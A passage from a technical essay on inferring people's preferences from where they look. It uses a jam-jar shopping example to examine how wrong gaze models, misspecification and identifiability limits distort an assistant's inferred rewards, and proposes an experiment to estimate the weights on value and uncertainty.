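The mixture is wrong in the opposite direction if her gaze follows value alone. The seven looks at B are then good evidence for B, and 0.98 is the correct answer. A learner using the uncertainty model ignores this evidence and stays at 0.5. A learner using the mixture does worse and ends at 0.09, because it subtracts an effect of uncertainty that is absent. With unlimited looks it infers r − 2s, so if B is better by 1, it infers that A is better by 0.6.

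In general, if the true exchange rate is ρ and the learner assumes ρ', then

error in the inferred reward of item i = (ρ − ρ') × s_i

again up to a constant. With two jars, the learner ranks them wrongly when the error favours the worse jar and exceeds the real difference in reward. For A and B, whose uncertainties differ by 0.8, an exchange rate that is off by 0.5 shifts the comparison by 0.4. This is harmless if she strongly prefers one jar, but can reverse the ranking if she nearly likes them equally.

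### Looks that depend on earlier looks

The figure of 0.09 assumes that her uncertainty about B stays at 1.0 through all ten looks. If each look gives her a signal with noise n = 1, her uncertainty about B falls to 0.71 after one look at it and 0.38 after six. The mixture then predicts fewer and fewer looks at B, so the later ones are stronger evidence that she likes it. Suppose she looks at the jars in the order B, B, A, B, B, A, B, B, A, B. If her estimates of the two jars' values stay the same, the mixture now gives B a probability of 0.73.

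A learner with the right exchange rate can therefore still get the wrong answer if its model of how fast people learn is wrong. If her looks were noisier, her uncertainty would hardly change and the answer would stay closer to 0.09.

Looks can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to reward, such as a reluctance to move the eyes far. If the ten looks contained only as much evidence as five independent ones, the value model's factor of e⁴ would shrink to e², and its probability for B would fall from 0.98 to 0.88. The theory of wrong models is less developed for dependent observations. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) offer what they call a preliminary extension to observations with different distributions, but it still requires independent observations.

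### Who and what the learner misjudges

The bias favours novel objects, because people know least about them, and text that is hard to read. Suppose a shopper starts with an uncertainty of 1.0 about each of two new jars and looks at each label four times. Her uncertainty falls to 0.45 for the jar with a clear label (n = 1), but only to 0.83 for the jar with small type (n = 3). With an exchange rate of 2, the value model would then give the jar with small type a bonus of about 0.8 over the other.

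With hazards, the learner can infer a reward with the wrong sign, as it could with the fragile glass near the ladle. If a driver is monitoring a cyclist, a learner using the value model would infer that she wants to reach the cyclist. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework* (2022) describes work by Aronson and colleagues that found distinct gaze patterns for monitoring and for planning when people share control of a robot. A learner that could recognise monitoring glances might avoid some of these mistakes.

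A newcomer who is equally unsure about every jar has the same s for all of them, so the bias becomes part of the constant and doesn't affect the ranking. The bias will distort the ranking once she knows some of the jars and not others. If her uncertainty about a jar falls from 1.0 to 0.2 over several visits, the value model's estimate drops by 1.6, and the assistant may infer that she likes the jar less when her preference hasn't changed.

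*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, even those that model people's mistakes, assume that a person follows a fixed policy. That assumption fails for anyone still learning a task. A new driver who keeps looking down at the gear lever is probably unsure which gear she is in, and will look at it less after a month of practice.

### From a long look to a purchase

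Suppose the assistant can replace jar A with jar B in the shopper's weekly order. After the ten looks, the value model gives B a probability of 0.98, so the assistant expects her to gain 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 from the swap. If the mixture with fixed uncertainties is correct, her expected loss from the swap is 0.82.

The assistant could ask her first. Asking would prevent a loss of 1 if B turned out to be the worse jar, but the value model makes that so unlikely that asking is worth only 0.02. If interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant makes the swap without asking. Under the mixture, the assistant would plan to keep A, and asking would be worth 0.09 because B might still be better. Under the uncertainty model, asking would be worth 0.5. The value model therefore causes the mistake and also removes the assistant's reason to check.

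Searching a large catalogue makes this worse. An assistant that looks for the highest r̂ will tend to find products whose reward is greatly overestimated, as well as products she would like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem in chatbots, where optimising a flawed reward estimate leads to responses that score better than their quality warrants. In the catalogue, the flawed estimate would favour organic food and products with small print.

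Some robots already act directly on gaze. *Gaze2Act* (2026) calls gaze a cue that "closely reflects human intent" and uses it continuously to guide a robot. In *Intent at a Glance*, Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe GAMMA, a system for controlling a robot arm by looking at objects. If the user's gaze stays within a small area for at least two seconds, GAMMA marks the place on a picture and asks an AI model what the user wants done with the objects there. The best model they tested was right in 94 per cent of the tabletop scenes they designed and 73 per cent of scenes from an existing robotics dataset.

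Two seconds is much longer than a typical fixation, so the threshold excludes ordinary glances. But someone studying the label on an unfamiliar bottle might look for that long, and the arm might then pick the bottle up. GAMMA's users know they are giving commands with their eyes, so its assumption is more reasonable for them than it would be for a shopper. Even so, participants preferred a gaze-controlled panel that took more than twice as much of their time, because it gave them a greater sense of control.

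### When small mistakes stay small

Other work has studied how much any error in a model of behaviour can distort the inferred reward. The most pessimistic result is in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), which measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. The paper shows that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

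To prove this, Hong and colleagues change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, the learner observes one action, and a person with particular rewards is a billion times more likely than the model expects to choose from a tiny range around it. They consider such people unlikely to exist.

They also prove a more hopeful result. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least some amount c. Then

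expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the two policies

For the two jars, suppose the learner knows that the difference in reward is between −1 and 1. When A is better by 1 and b_u = 2, the divergence is 0.31 and c is 0.064, so the theorem limits the error to 3.1. No two candidates differ by more than 2, so this limit rules out none of them. With b_u = 0.2, the divergence is 0.0026 and c is 0.18, which gives a limit of 0.17, just above the actual error of 0.16. The theorem is therefore useful only when uncertainty has a slight effect on gaze.

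Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic result on simulated people who planned only a short way ahead, misunderstood their environment or were still learning the task. Small errors in the learner's model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also built a model of human play from 10 people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, and the inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model got closer to this one. The unknown reward in that game was a single number, the location of the landing pad.

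Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether the learner ranks things correctly. They show that a wrong model is harmless exactly when the person's real behaviour is what the model would predict for another reward function equivalent to the true one. The mixture is the value model applied to r + (b_u/b_v)s, but it can fail this condition because this reward function need not rank the jars as r does.

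Their theorems guarantee that a softmax learner identifies the best action if the person takes it most often, whatever the other probabilities are. This condition fails in the jar example, where she looks most at B although A is the best. To recover the whole ranking of policies, the learner can be wrong only about the inverse temperature. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a wrong inverse temperature only rescales the reward.

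A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way. The paper proves that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a small error after every small change in the person's policy. Even a tiny mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the state, rules out any guarantee that the error is below 0.5.

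Skalse and Abate measure error differently from Hong and colleagues, which is why these results seem to contradict the bound that Hong and colleagues proved. If one shopper prefers A by 0.01 and another prefers B by 0.01, their gaze is almost identical, so a slight mistake could lead the learner to confuse them. Hong and colleagues would call this a small error because the rewards are close, while Skalse and Abate would call it a large one because the rankings are opposite. Hong and colleagues' measure is more relevant to someone buying jam, since the wrong jar lowers her reward by only 0.01. Skalse and Abate's measure matters more if the assistant will use the reward in new situations that could magnify the difference.

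Skalse and Abate criticise the more hopeful result for assuming that a single reward function fits best and for not establishing when strong log-concavity holds. They also acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their own negative results. An assistant that learns one number per jar restricts them in this way, but the true reward must then fit that form.

The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every simulated person as a softmax chooser harmed reward inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did when the learner knew the type. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of the person's options can be catastrophic. An assistant makes this mistake if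 it assumes the shopper is choosing between two jars when she is comparing their price tags.

Better knowledge of beliefs should reduce the error in the inferred reward. In the mixture, an error of e in the learner's estimate of s_i changes the inferred reward by (b_u/b_v) × e. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for a more general problem, in which the bias shrinks with the square root of the average error in beliefs, so halving the bias requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

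### Averaging over models of gaze

An assistant that doesn't know why people look where they do can keep several fixation models and weight each by how well it predicts the looks. Suppose it starts with equal weights on the value model, the uncertainty model and the mixture from the table. After the ten looks, the weights are 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32. The weighted average of the models' probabilities that B is better is 0.52.

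This answer is sensible, since the looks are weak evidence of which jar she prefers unless the assistant knows which model is right. It also gives the assistant a reason to ask her. But the weights are nearly equal because the three models predict the ten looks about equally well, and more looks at the same two jars may not help tell the models apart. If the size of the difference in reward is unknown, the value model and the mixture can both match any split of looks between the jars, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as purchases.

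Averaging also works only if the list includes a reasonably good model. If all the models leave out salience, the weight will shift towards whichever one best reproduces the effect of salience, and that model may give the wrong reward.

### Estimating the weight on uncertainty for each person

A calibration task could measure b_u directly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used this approach to estimate the inverse temperature of choices. They gave simulated people four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The estimated inverse temperature worked about as well as the true one.

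To estimate b_u from gaze, the assistant could show the shopper two jars that she rates equally but knows unequally well. If their uncertainties differ by 0.8 and 83 per cent of her looks go to the less familiar jar, b_u is ln(0.83/0.17)/0.8, or about 2. With 20 independent looks, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.75. As b_u rises from 1.25 to 2.75, one standard error either side of 2, the probability that B is better in the ten-look example falls from 0.42 to 0.02. Using 200 calibration looks would reduce the standard error to 0.24.

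The calibration should also resemble the task the assistant will use it for, because the weight on uncertainty varies widely between experiments and can change within a single decision.

### Giving gaze less weight

The simplest remedy is to give gaze less weight by raising the fixation likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, which multiplies its effect on the log odds by η. With η = 0.25, the value model's probability for B after the ten looks falls from 0.98 to 0.73.

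This makes the learner less confident, but the ten looks still favour B however small η is, and enough further looks will make the learner sure of B. With η = 0.1, a hundred looks have the same effect as ten at full weight.

Giving gaze less weight is most useful when the learner has other evidence. Suppose the shopper has also bought A three times, and each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of A by e. With gaze at full weight, the looks outweigh the purchases and the assistant gives B a probability of 0.73. With η = 0.25, that probability falls to 0.12.

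Ghosal and colleagues likewise advise underestimating the inverse temperature when in doubt, because when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed inverse temperature rises. For gaze, assuming a lower b_v can have a different effect from lowering η. If the learner is choosing only between "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", both changes make it less confident. If it is estimating the size of the difference, lowering η widens its uncertainty range, while halving the assumed b_v doubles the estimate. In the example where A is really better by 1, the assistant would then conclude that B is better by 1.2 instead of 0.6.

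## When rewards can be identified from fixations

A reward function is identifiable under a model of gaze if unlimited data would single it out. Even with the right model, a learner could watch a shopper for years and not know what she likes, because two different sets of tastes may produce exactly the same looks. Identifiability is a separate question from whether the learner has enough data. Twenty looks are too few to tell whether she looks at jar B 50 or 60 per cent of the time, but twenty thousand are enough. If two reward functions both predict 55 per cent, however, more looks will never separate them.

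Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite. They compare sources of data by the ambiguity each leaves about the reward function, and ask whether that ambiguity matters for the task at hand. For example, adding ten to the worth of every jar doesn't change which one the assistant should buy.

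### What actions leave open

Even a learner that sees only actions can't recover everything. As well as the unit and the constant, it can't tell at which step the reward arrives. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a softmax planner behaves the same way if we give each state s any number Φ(s) and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(next state)]

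where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the shopper walks to the jam shelf, picks a jar and leaves. A learner can add 10 to the reward for picking any jar if it also takes 9 off the walk to the shelf, because 10 units one step later are worth 9 now. Her behaviour cannot show which version is right. Researchers call this change reward shaping.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a person's policy and the value of each state together determine the rewards, if the learner knows the environment, the discount factor and the inverse temperature. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so knowing them perfectly gives the learner only n × (k − 1) numbers. The n missing numbers are the state values, and any choice of them fits the policy. *Fast Rates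 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, where the rewards for situations that never arise under the person's policy also remain undetermined.

Extra information can make rewards identifiable. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state, which Kang calls an anchor action. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines used replacement as the anchor and took its price as given. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone with the same rewards under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are different enough if their equations determine all but one of the 2n state values.

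These results assume that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, and observe that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, someone who maximises R acts exactly like someone who minimises −R.

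Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because one of the simplest is that the person wants nothing and just follows her habits. (This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation.) Observing her in more environments resolves the ambiguity from reward shaping, but not necessarily the ambiguity between what she wants and how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot get from observation alone.

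A fixation likelihood maps rewards to looks as a planner maps rewards to actions, so it has the same problem. Under the value model, a shopper with b_v = 1 who values three jars at 5, 4 and 1 looks at them exactly as often as a shopper with b_v = −1 who values them at −5, −4 and −1. In the experiment with electric shocks, participants looked more at the options they valued less, as the second shopper does.

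### Two unknowns in one score

Under the mixture model, if her estimates equal the true rewards, the learner can infer only the sum b_v r_i + b_u s_i for each jar from her looks, up to a constant. If both the rewards and the uncertainties are unknown, the learner can't separate them, because a change in a jar's reward can be offset by a change in its uncertainty.

With b_v = 1 and b_u = 2, the shopper's sums for the usual jam, the new flavour and the pickle are 5.4, 6 and 5, although she likes the usual jam best. A second shopper who had an uncertainty of 0.2 about each jar and valued them at 5, 5.6 and 4.6 would have the same sums. Both would look most often at the new flavour, but only the second likes it best. Knowing b_v and b_u exactly would not help the assistant tell the two shoppers apart.

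A Bayesian learner then relies on its prior for what the looks can't determine. Suppose the assistant knows everything about one jar and compares another with it. Its prior for the other jar's reward, r, has a standard deviation of 1, and its prior for her uncertainty about that jar, s, has a standard deviation of 0.5. We treat the two as normal and independent. With the same weights, the assistant can learn r + 2s exactly from unlimited looks. The two terms contribute equally to the variance of that sum, so learning it halves the variance of r. The assistant's standard deviation for r therefore can't fall from 1 to below 0.71, however many looks it sees.

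### When value and uncertainty move together

Suppose now that a researcher has measured both r and s for every jar and wants to estimate the weights. This fails if the two lie exactly on a line, s_i = a + k r_i, because the score becomes

b_v r_i + b_u (a + k r_i) = (b_v + k b_u) r_i + constant

Only the combination b_v + k b_u affects fixations, so a shopper who looks only at what she values can produce the same fixations as one who looks only at what she is unsure of.

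The combination can also be zero. With b_v = 1, b_u = 2 and k = −0.5, better-liked jars are also better known, and the two effects cancel. If s = 3 − 0.5r, the three jars have uncertainties of 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and every score is 6. She looks at each jar a third of the time, as she would if she liked them in the opposite order. If k were −1, she would look most at what she liked least. An assistant that knew the weights and the line could still infer her rewards from where she looks when k = −1, but not when the combination is zero.

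Most correlations are weaker than this. The weights are then identifiable, but estimating them takes more data. For N independent looks, the variance of the estimate of b_v is approximately

1 / [N × V × (1 − ρ²)]

where V is the variance of value among the jars and ρ is the correlation between value and uncertainty, both weighted by how often she looks at each jar. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. A study that needs 1,000 looks when value and uncertainty are unrelated therefore needs about 5,300 or 50,000. For the usual jam, the new flavour and the pickle, the correlation is −0.96 and the factor is 13.

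### Why liking and knowing go together

People learn most about the things they choose. Suppose the shopper starts with an uncertainty of 2 about every jar, and each tasting gives her a signal with noise of 1. After 25 breakfasts with her usual jam, her uncertainty about it is 0.2. If she tries another jar once, dislikes it and never buys it again, her uncertainty about that one stays at 0.9. Her purchases have made her less uncertain about the jam she values more.

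Value and uncertainty can also rise together, because larger rewards often vary more. Suppose several lottery tickets each have an even chance of winning. A ticket with a £10 prize is worth £5 on average, with a standard deviation of £5, and a ticket with a £100 prize is worth £50, with a standard deviation of £50. Value and uncertainty are equal for every such ticket, so k is 1 and the weights can't be separated, however many fixations are recorded.

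Rating scales can create a false correlation between how much people like something and how uncertain they are about it. Suppose someone's liking for a snack averages 100 on a scale that ends at 100, and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. She has to give 100 whenever her liking is above 100, so the standard deviation of her ratings is only 5.8. A researcher who measured uncertainty by how much repeated ratings vary would conclude that she is unusually certain how much she likes the snack. People who have no idea how much they would like something may also put the slider in the middle, which makes middling ratings look uncertain.

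Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, measured how certainty relates to value for snacks. They recruited 50 people and excluded six. Each person rated 150 snacks from 1 to 100 and said after each rating how sure they were. People were surer about snacks they rated higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.254. If the Pearson correlation is similar, it would increase the variance of the estimates by only 7 per cent.

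The relationship behind that average is U-shaped, however. Very high and very low ratings almost always came with high certainty, while people were sure of some middling ratings and unsure of others. The two arms of the U partly cancel in a correlation over the whole scale, but many experiments on choice remove one arm by leaving out the snacks people dislike. For example, suppose liking, x, is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and uncertainty is 1 − x². The correlation is zero over the whole range but −0.97 over the upper half, which makes the variance of the estimates 16 times as large. Real ratings scatter widely around the curve, so the actual increase would be smaller, but dropping the disliked items could still make a mild problem serious.

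### Why two equally uncertain jars look alike

The value-of-information model has a different problem, which remains even if the learner knows the shopper's uncertainties exactly. Suppose the shopper is choosing between two jars. Her estimate for jar 1 is higher by d, so without looking again she would take jar 1. Another look at either jar changes her estimate of it by a random amount e. She is equally uncertain about both jars and can read them equally easily, so e has the same distribution for both, and that distribution is symmetric around zero.

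A look at jar 2 helps only if its estimate rises past jar 1's. The expected gain is

E[max(0, e − d)]

A look at jar 1 helps only if its estimate falls below jar 2's, so that she switches. The expected gain is

E[max(0, −e − d)]

Since −e has the same distribution as e, the two gains are equal. A softmax over them splits her looks equally between the jars, no matter which she prefers or how strongly, so where she looks carries no information about her preference.

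The symmetry holds even if she plans several looks ahead. With two jars, the higher estimate equals the average of the two estimates plus half the distance between them. She can't expect a look to raise or lower the average, so only the distance affects where she should look and when she should stop. Suppose she expects both jars to be worth 5. Her scanpaths have the same probabilities if the jars are really worth 8 and 6 as if they are worth 2 and 4, because each jar's value differs from her expectation by the same amount in the opposite direction. She tends to buy jar 1 in the first case and jar 2 in the second.

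An assistant can resolve this ambiguity if it knows that jars usually turn out better than she expects. The case with worths of 2 and 4 is then improbable. She tends to stop and buy just after a jar pleasantly surprises her, so her last look is some evidence of what she prefers.

Adding a third jar helps only a little. If she estimates the worth of three jars at 5, 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, learning the exact worth of either of the first two raises the expected worth of her choice by 0.083. Learning the exact worth of the third raises it by about 0.000007. Her looks would show which jar is worst, but not which of the other two is best, because she would divide them equally between those two.

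### Data that separate the two

Looking at an item changes the shopper's uncertainty about it but not its reward. With the noise that Callaway and colleagues estimated, four seconds of looking reduces an uncertainty of 1 to 0.38. Suppose the shopper starts with an uncertainty of 1 about each of two jars and looks at one of them for four seconds. Under the mixture, if her estimates stay the same, the log odds of looking next at the other jar rise by 0.62 × b_u. A learner can therefore estimate b_u by comparing the odds before and after, even if it doesn't have the value of either jar to her. Once it has b_u and the uncertainties, it can subtract their effect from the log odds of every look.

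Her estimates may change as she looks, though. In the model fitted to choices between two snacks, people expect the snacks to be worth less than they are, so looking at an average snack for a second raises its estimated value by about 0.33 standard deviations and lowers uncertainty by 0.36. If b_v and b_u are equal, these changes almost cancel, and a learner that ignored the rise in estimated value would conclude that uncertainty had hardly any effect. Looking may also change estimates without supplying evidence. In Wise and colleagues' best-fitting model of the shock experiment, looking at an image during the outcome directly raised the expected probability of a shock.

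Once a viewer has looked for long enough, her uncertainties are close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on value. Late fixations should therefore be the clearest evidence of value, but they are also the most likely to follow a decision she has already made, so a learner can't simply discard the early ones.

Purchases supply a second equation. Suppose her looks depend on r + 2s and her purchases depend on r − 0.1s, because she slightly prefers to buy what she knows. Compared with the usual jam, the new flavour scores 0.6 higher on looks and 1.08 lower on purchases. The only solution to both equations is that she is more uncertain about the new flavour by 0.8 and values it less by 1. There is a single solution because the weight of uncertainty relative to value differs between looks and purchases. If it were the same in both, the second equation would be redundant.

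A learner should allow for the possibility that purchases reflect certainty as well as value. Lee and Coricelli put both ratings on a common scale and found that certainty had a reliable effect on choice, about a ninth as large as the effect of value. Shoppers also buy new things to find out about them, in which case uncertainty makes a purchase more likely. An experimenter can remove this motive by offering each item only once, so that shoppers can't use what they learn in later choices. Outside the lab, the last jar a shopper buys before moving abroad might come closest to this condition.

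The time she takes to decide is also informative. In the value-of-information model of a choice between two jars, when she stops depends on the distance between her estimates, so a quick decision suggests that one jar seemed clearly better to her, and her purchase shows which one. In Lee and Coricelli's data, people chose faster when the ratings were further apart (a standardised coefficient of −0.21), while their certainty had no detectable effect on speed (−0.01). Decision times may therefore be better evidence of differences in value than of differences in uncertainty.

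An experimenter can also change what a person knows about an item without changing the item, for example by letting some people read about a jam in advance. The reward term is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when the learner compares looks between them. This is analogous to observing the same person in two environments. Blurring the label is less suitable because it changes how much a person can learn from each look. If a person's uncertainty is 1 and blurring raises the noise from 1 to 3, the expected information gain from a look falls from 0.35 to 0.05. Under the uncertainty model, she would then look at the blurred label less at first, even though she knows no more about the jam.

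Items of known value serve as the anchor action. If the shelf also holds vouchers worth £1 and £3, she has almost nothing more to learn about either after reading it. Any steady difference in how often she looks at them is then evidence of b_v for a £2 difference, so the learner can express the worth of the jams in pounds. The vouchers also let the learner assume that she prefers more money to less, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann require. Without that assumption, the learner could not determine the sign of b_v.

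Finally, a researcher can ask people how much they like each item and how sure they are. These reports are noisy. When Lee and Coricelli had another group rate 200 snacks three times, the correlation between how sure people felt about a snack and how much their ratings of it varied was only about −0.25. Error in measuring uncertainty can distort the estimated weight on value as well as the weight on uncertainty. Suppose half the variance in reported uncertainty is error, and true value and uncertainty are on a standard scale with a correlation of −0.5. If the true weights are b_v = 1 and b_u = 2, an ordinary regression of scores on the two ratings would give about 0.43 and 0.86.

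Asking people for ratings can also change the ratings they give. Average certainty in that group rose from 4.67 to 4.84 on a six-point scale over the three rounds, though this increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). The researcher should therefore collect ratings twice to estimate the error, and treat the later rating as closer to what people know when they reach the shelf.

### An experiment to estimate both weights

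One experiment could combine these remedies by using invented jars that pay money. Each jar has an average payoff of 20, 50 or 80 pence, and individual payoffs vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 pence. Before each choice, the participant sees 1, 4 or 16 past payoffs from each jar, which the experimenter has selected so that their mean equals the jar's average. Someone with no other expectations should then have an uncertainty of 20, 10 or 5 pence about that average. Combining the three averages with the three amounts of evidence gives nine kinds of jar, and using each kind equally often makes average payoff uncorrelated with amount of evidence.

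The participant then sees three jars on a screen. While she fixates a jar, it displays further payoffs, one at a time. The computer records each number, so the learner's data include what she saw as well as where she looked. She receives the average payoff of the jar she chooses, and that jar never appears again, so she has no reason to choose it out of curiosity. Some sets of jars include one with a fixed payoff printed on its lid, which serves as an anchor. The computer shuffles the jars' positions, and the analysis excludes fixations that probably came after the decision.

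We should estimate the weights together with the person's starting expectations and her tendency to look at certain positions. If we code the three levels of value as −1, 0 and 1 and she spreads her looks almost evenly, 900 independent looks would give b_v a standard error of about 0.05. At a correlation of 0.9, the same precision would take about 4,700 looks. Real fixations depend on one another, so the experiment would need more looks in either case.

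Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run a parameter-recovery test. They choose weights, simulate people who look according to those weights, fit the model to the simulated looks and check whether the fit recovers the original weights. Callaway and colleagues did this for their own model and report fairly high accuracy. They also report that repeating the whole fit on real data gave slightly different results, partly because the data only weakly identified some parameters. Their model was given each person's ratings, so the test did not show whether the model could recover preferences.

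The simulated people should include some with b_v at zero, some with b_u at zero and some with a negative b_v. The researchers should check that 95 per cent intervals contain the true weights about 95 per cent of the time, and that errors in the two estimates are not strongly correlated. A strong correlation would mean that the model still could not fully separate the effects of value and uncertainty. The researchers should then hide the payoffs and test whether the learner can recover them from the simulated fixations. They should also repeat the test with simulated people who follow the value-of-information or post-decision model, to see what results the mixture gives when it is the wrong model.

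The researchers can test the learner on a simulation in which fixations contain no information about which jar the simulated person prefers. To create one, they make uncertainty fall linearly with value, choose weights that make the effects of value and uncertainty on gaze cancel, and hold the person's beliefs fixed. The learner's posterior for the ranking should then match its prior. If the learner still produces a confident ranking, the confidence must come from its assumptions, and its rankings of real people's preferences may depend on those assumptions just as much.
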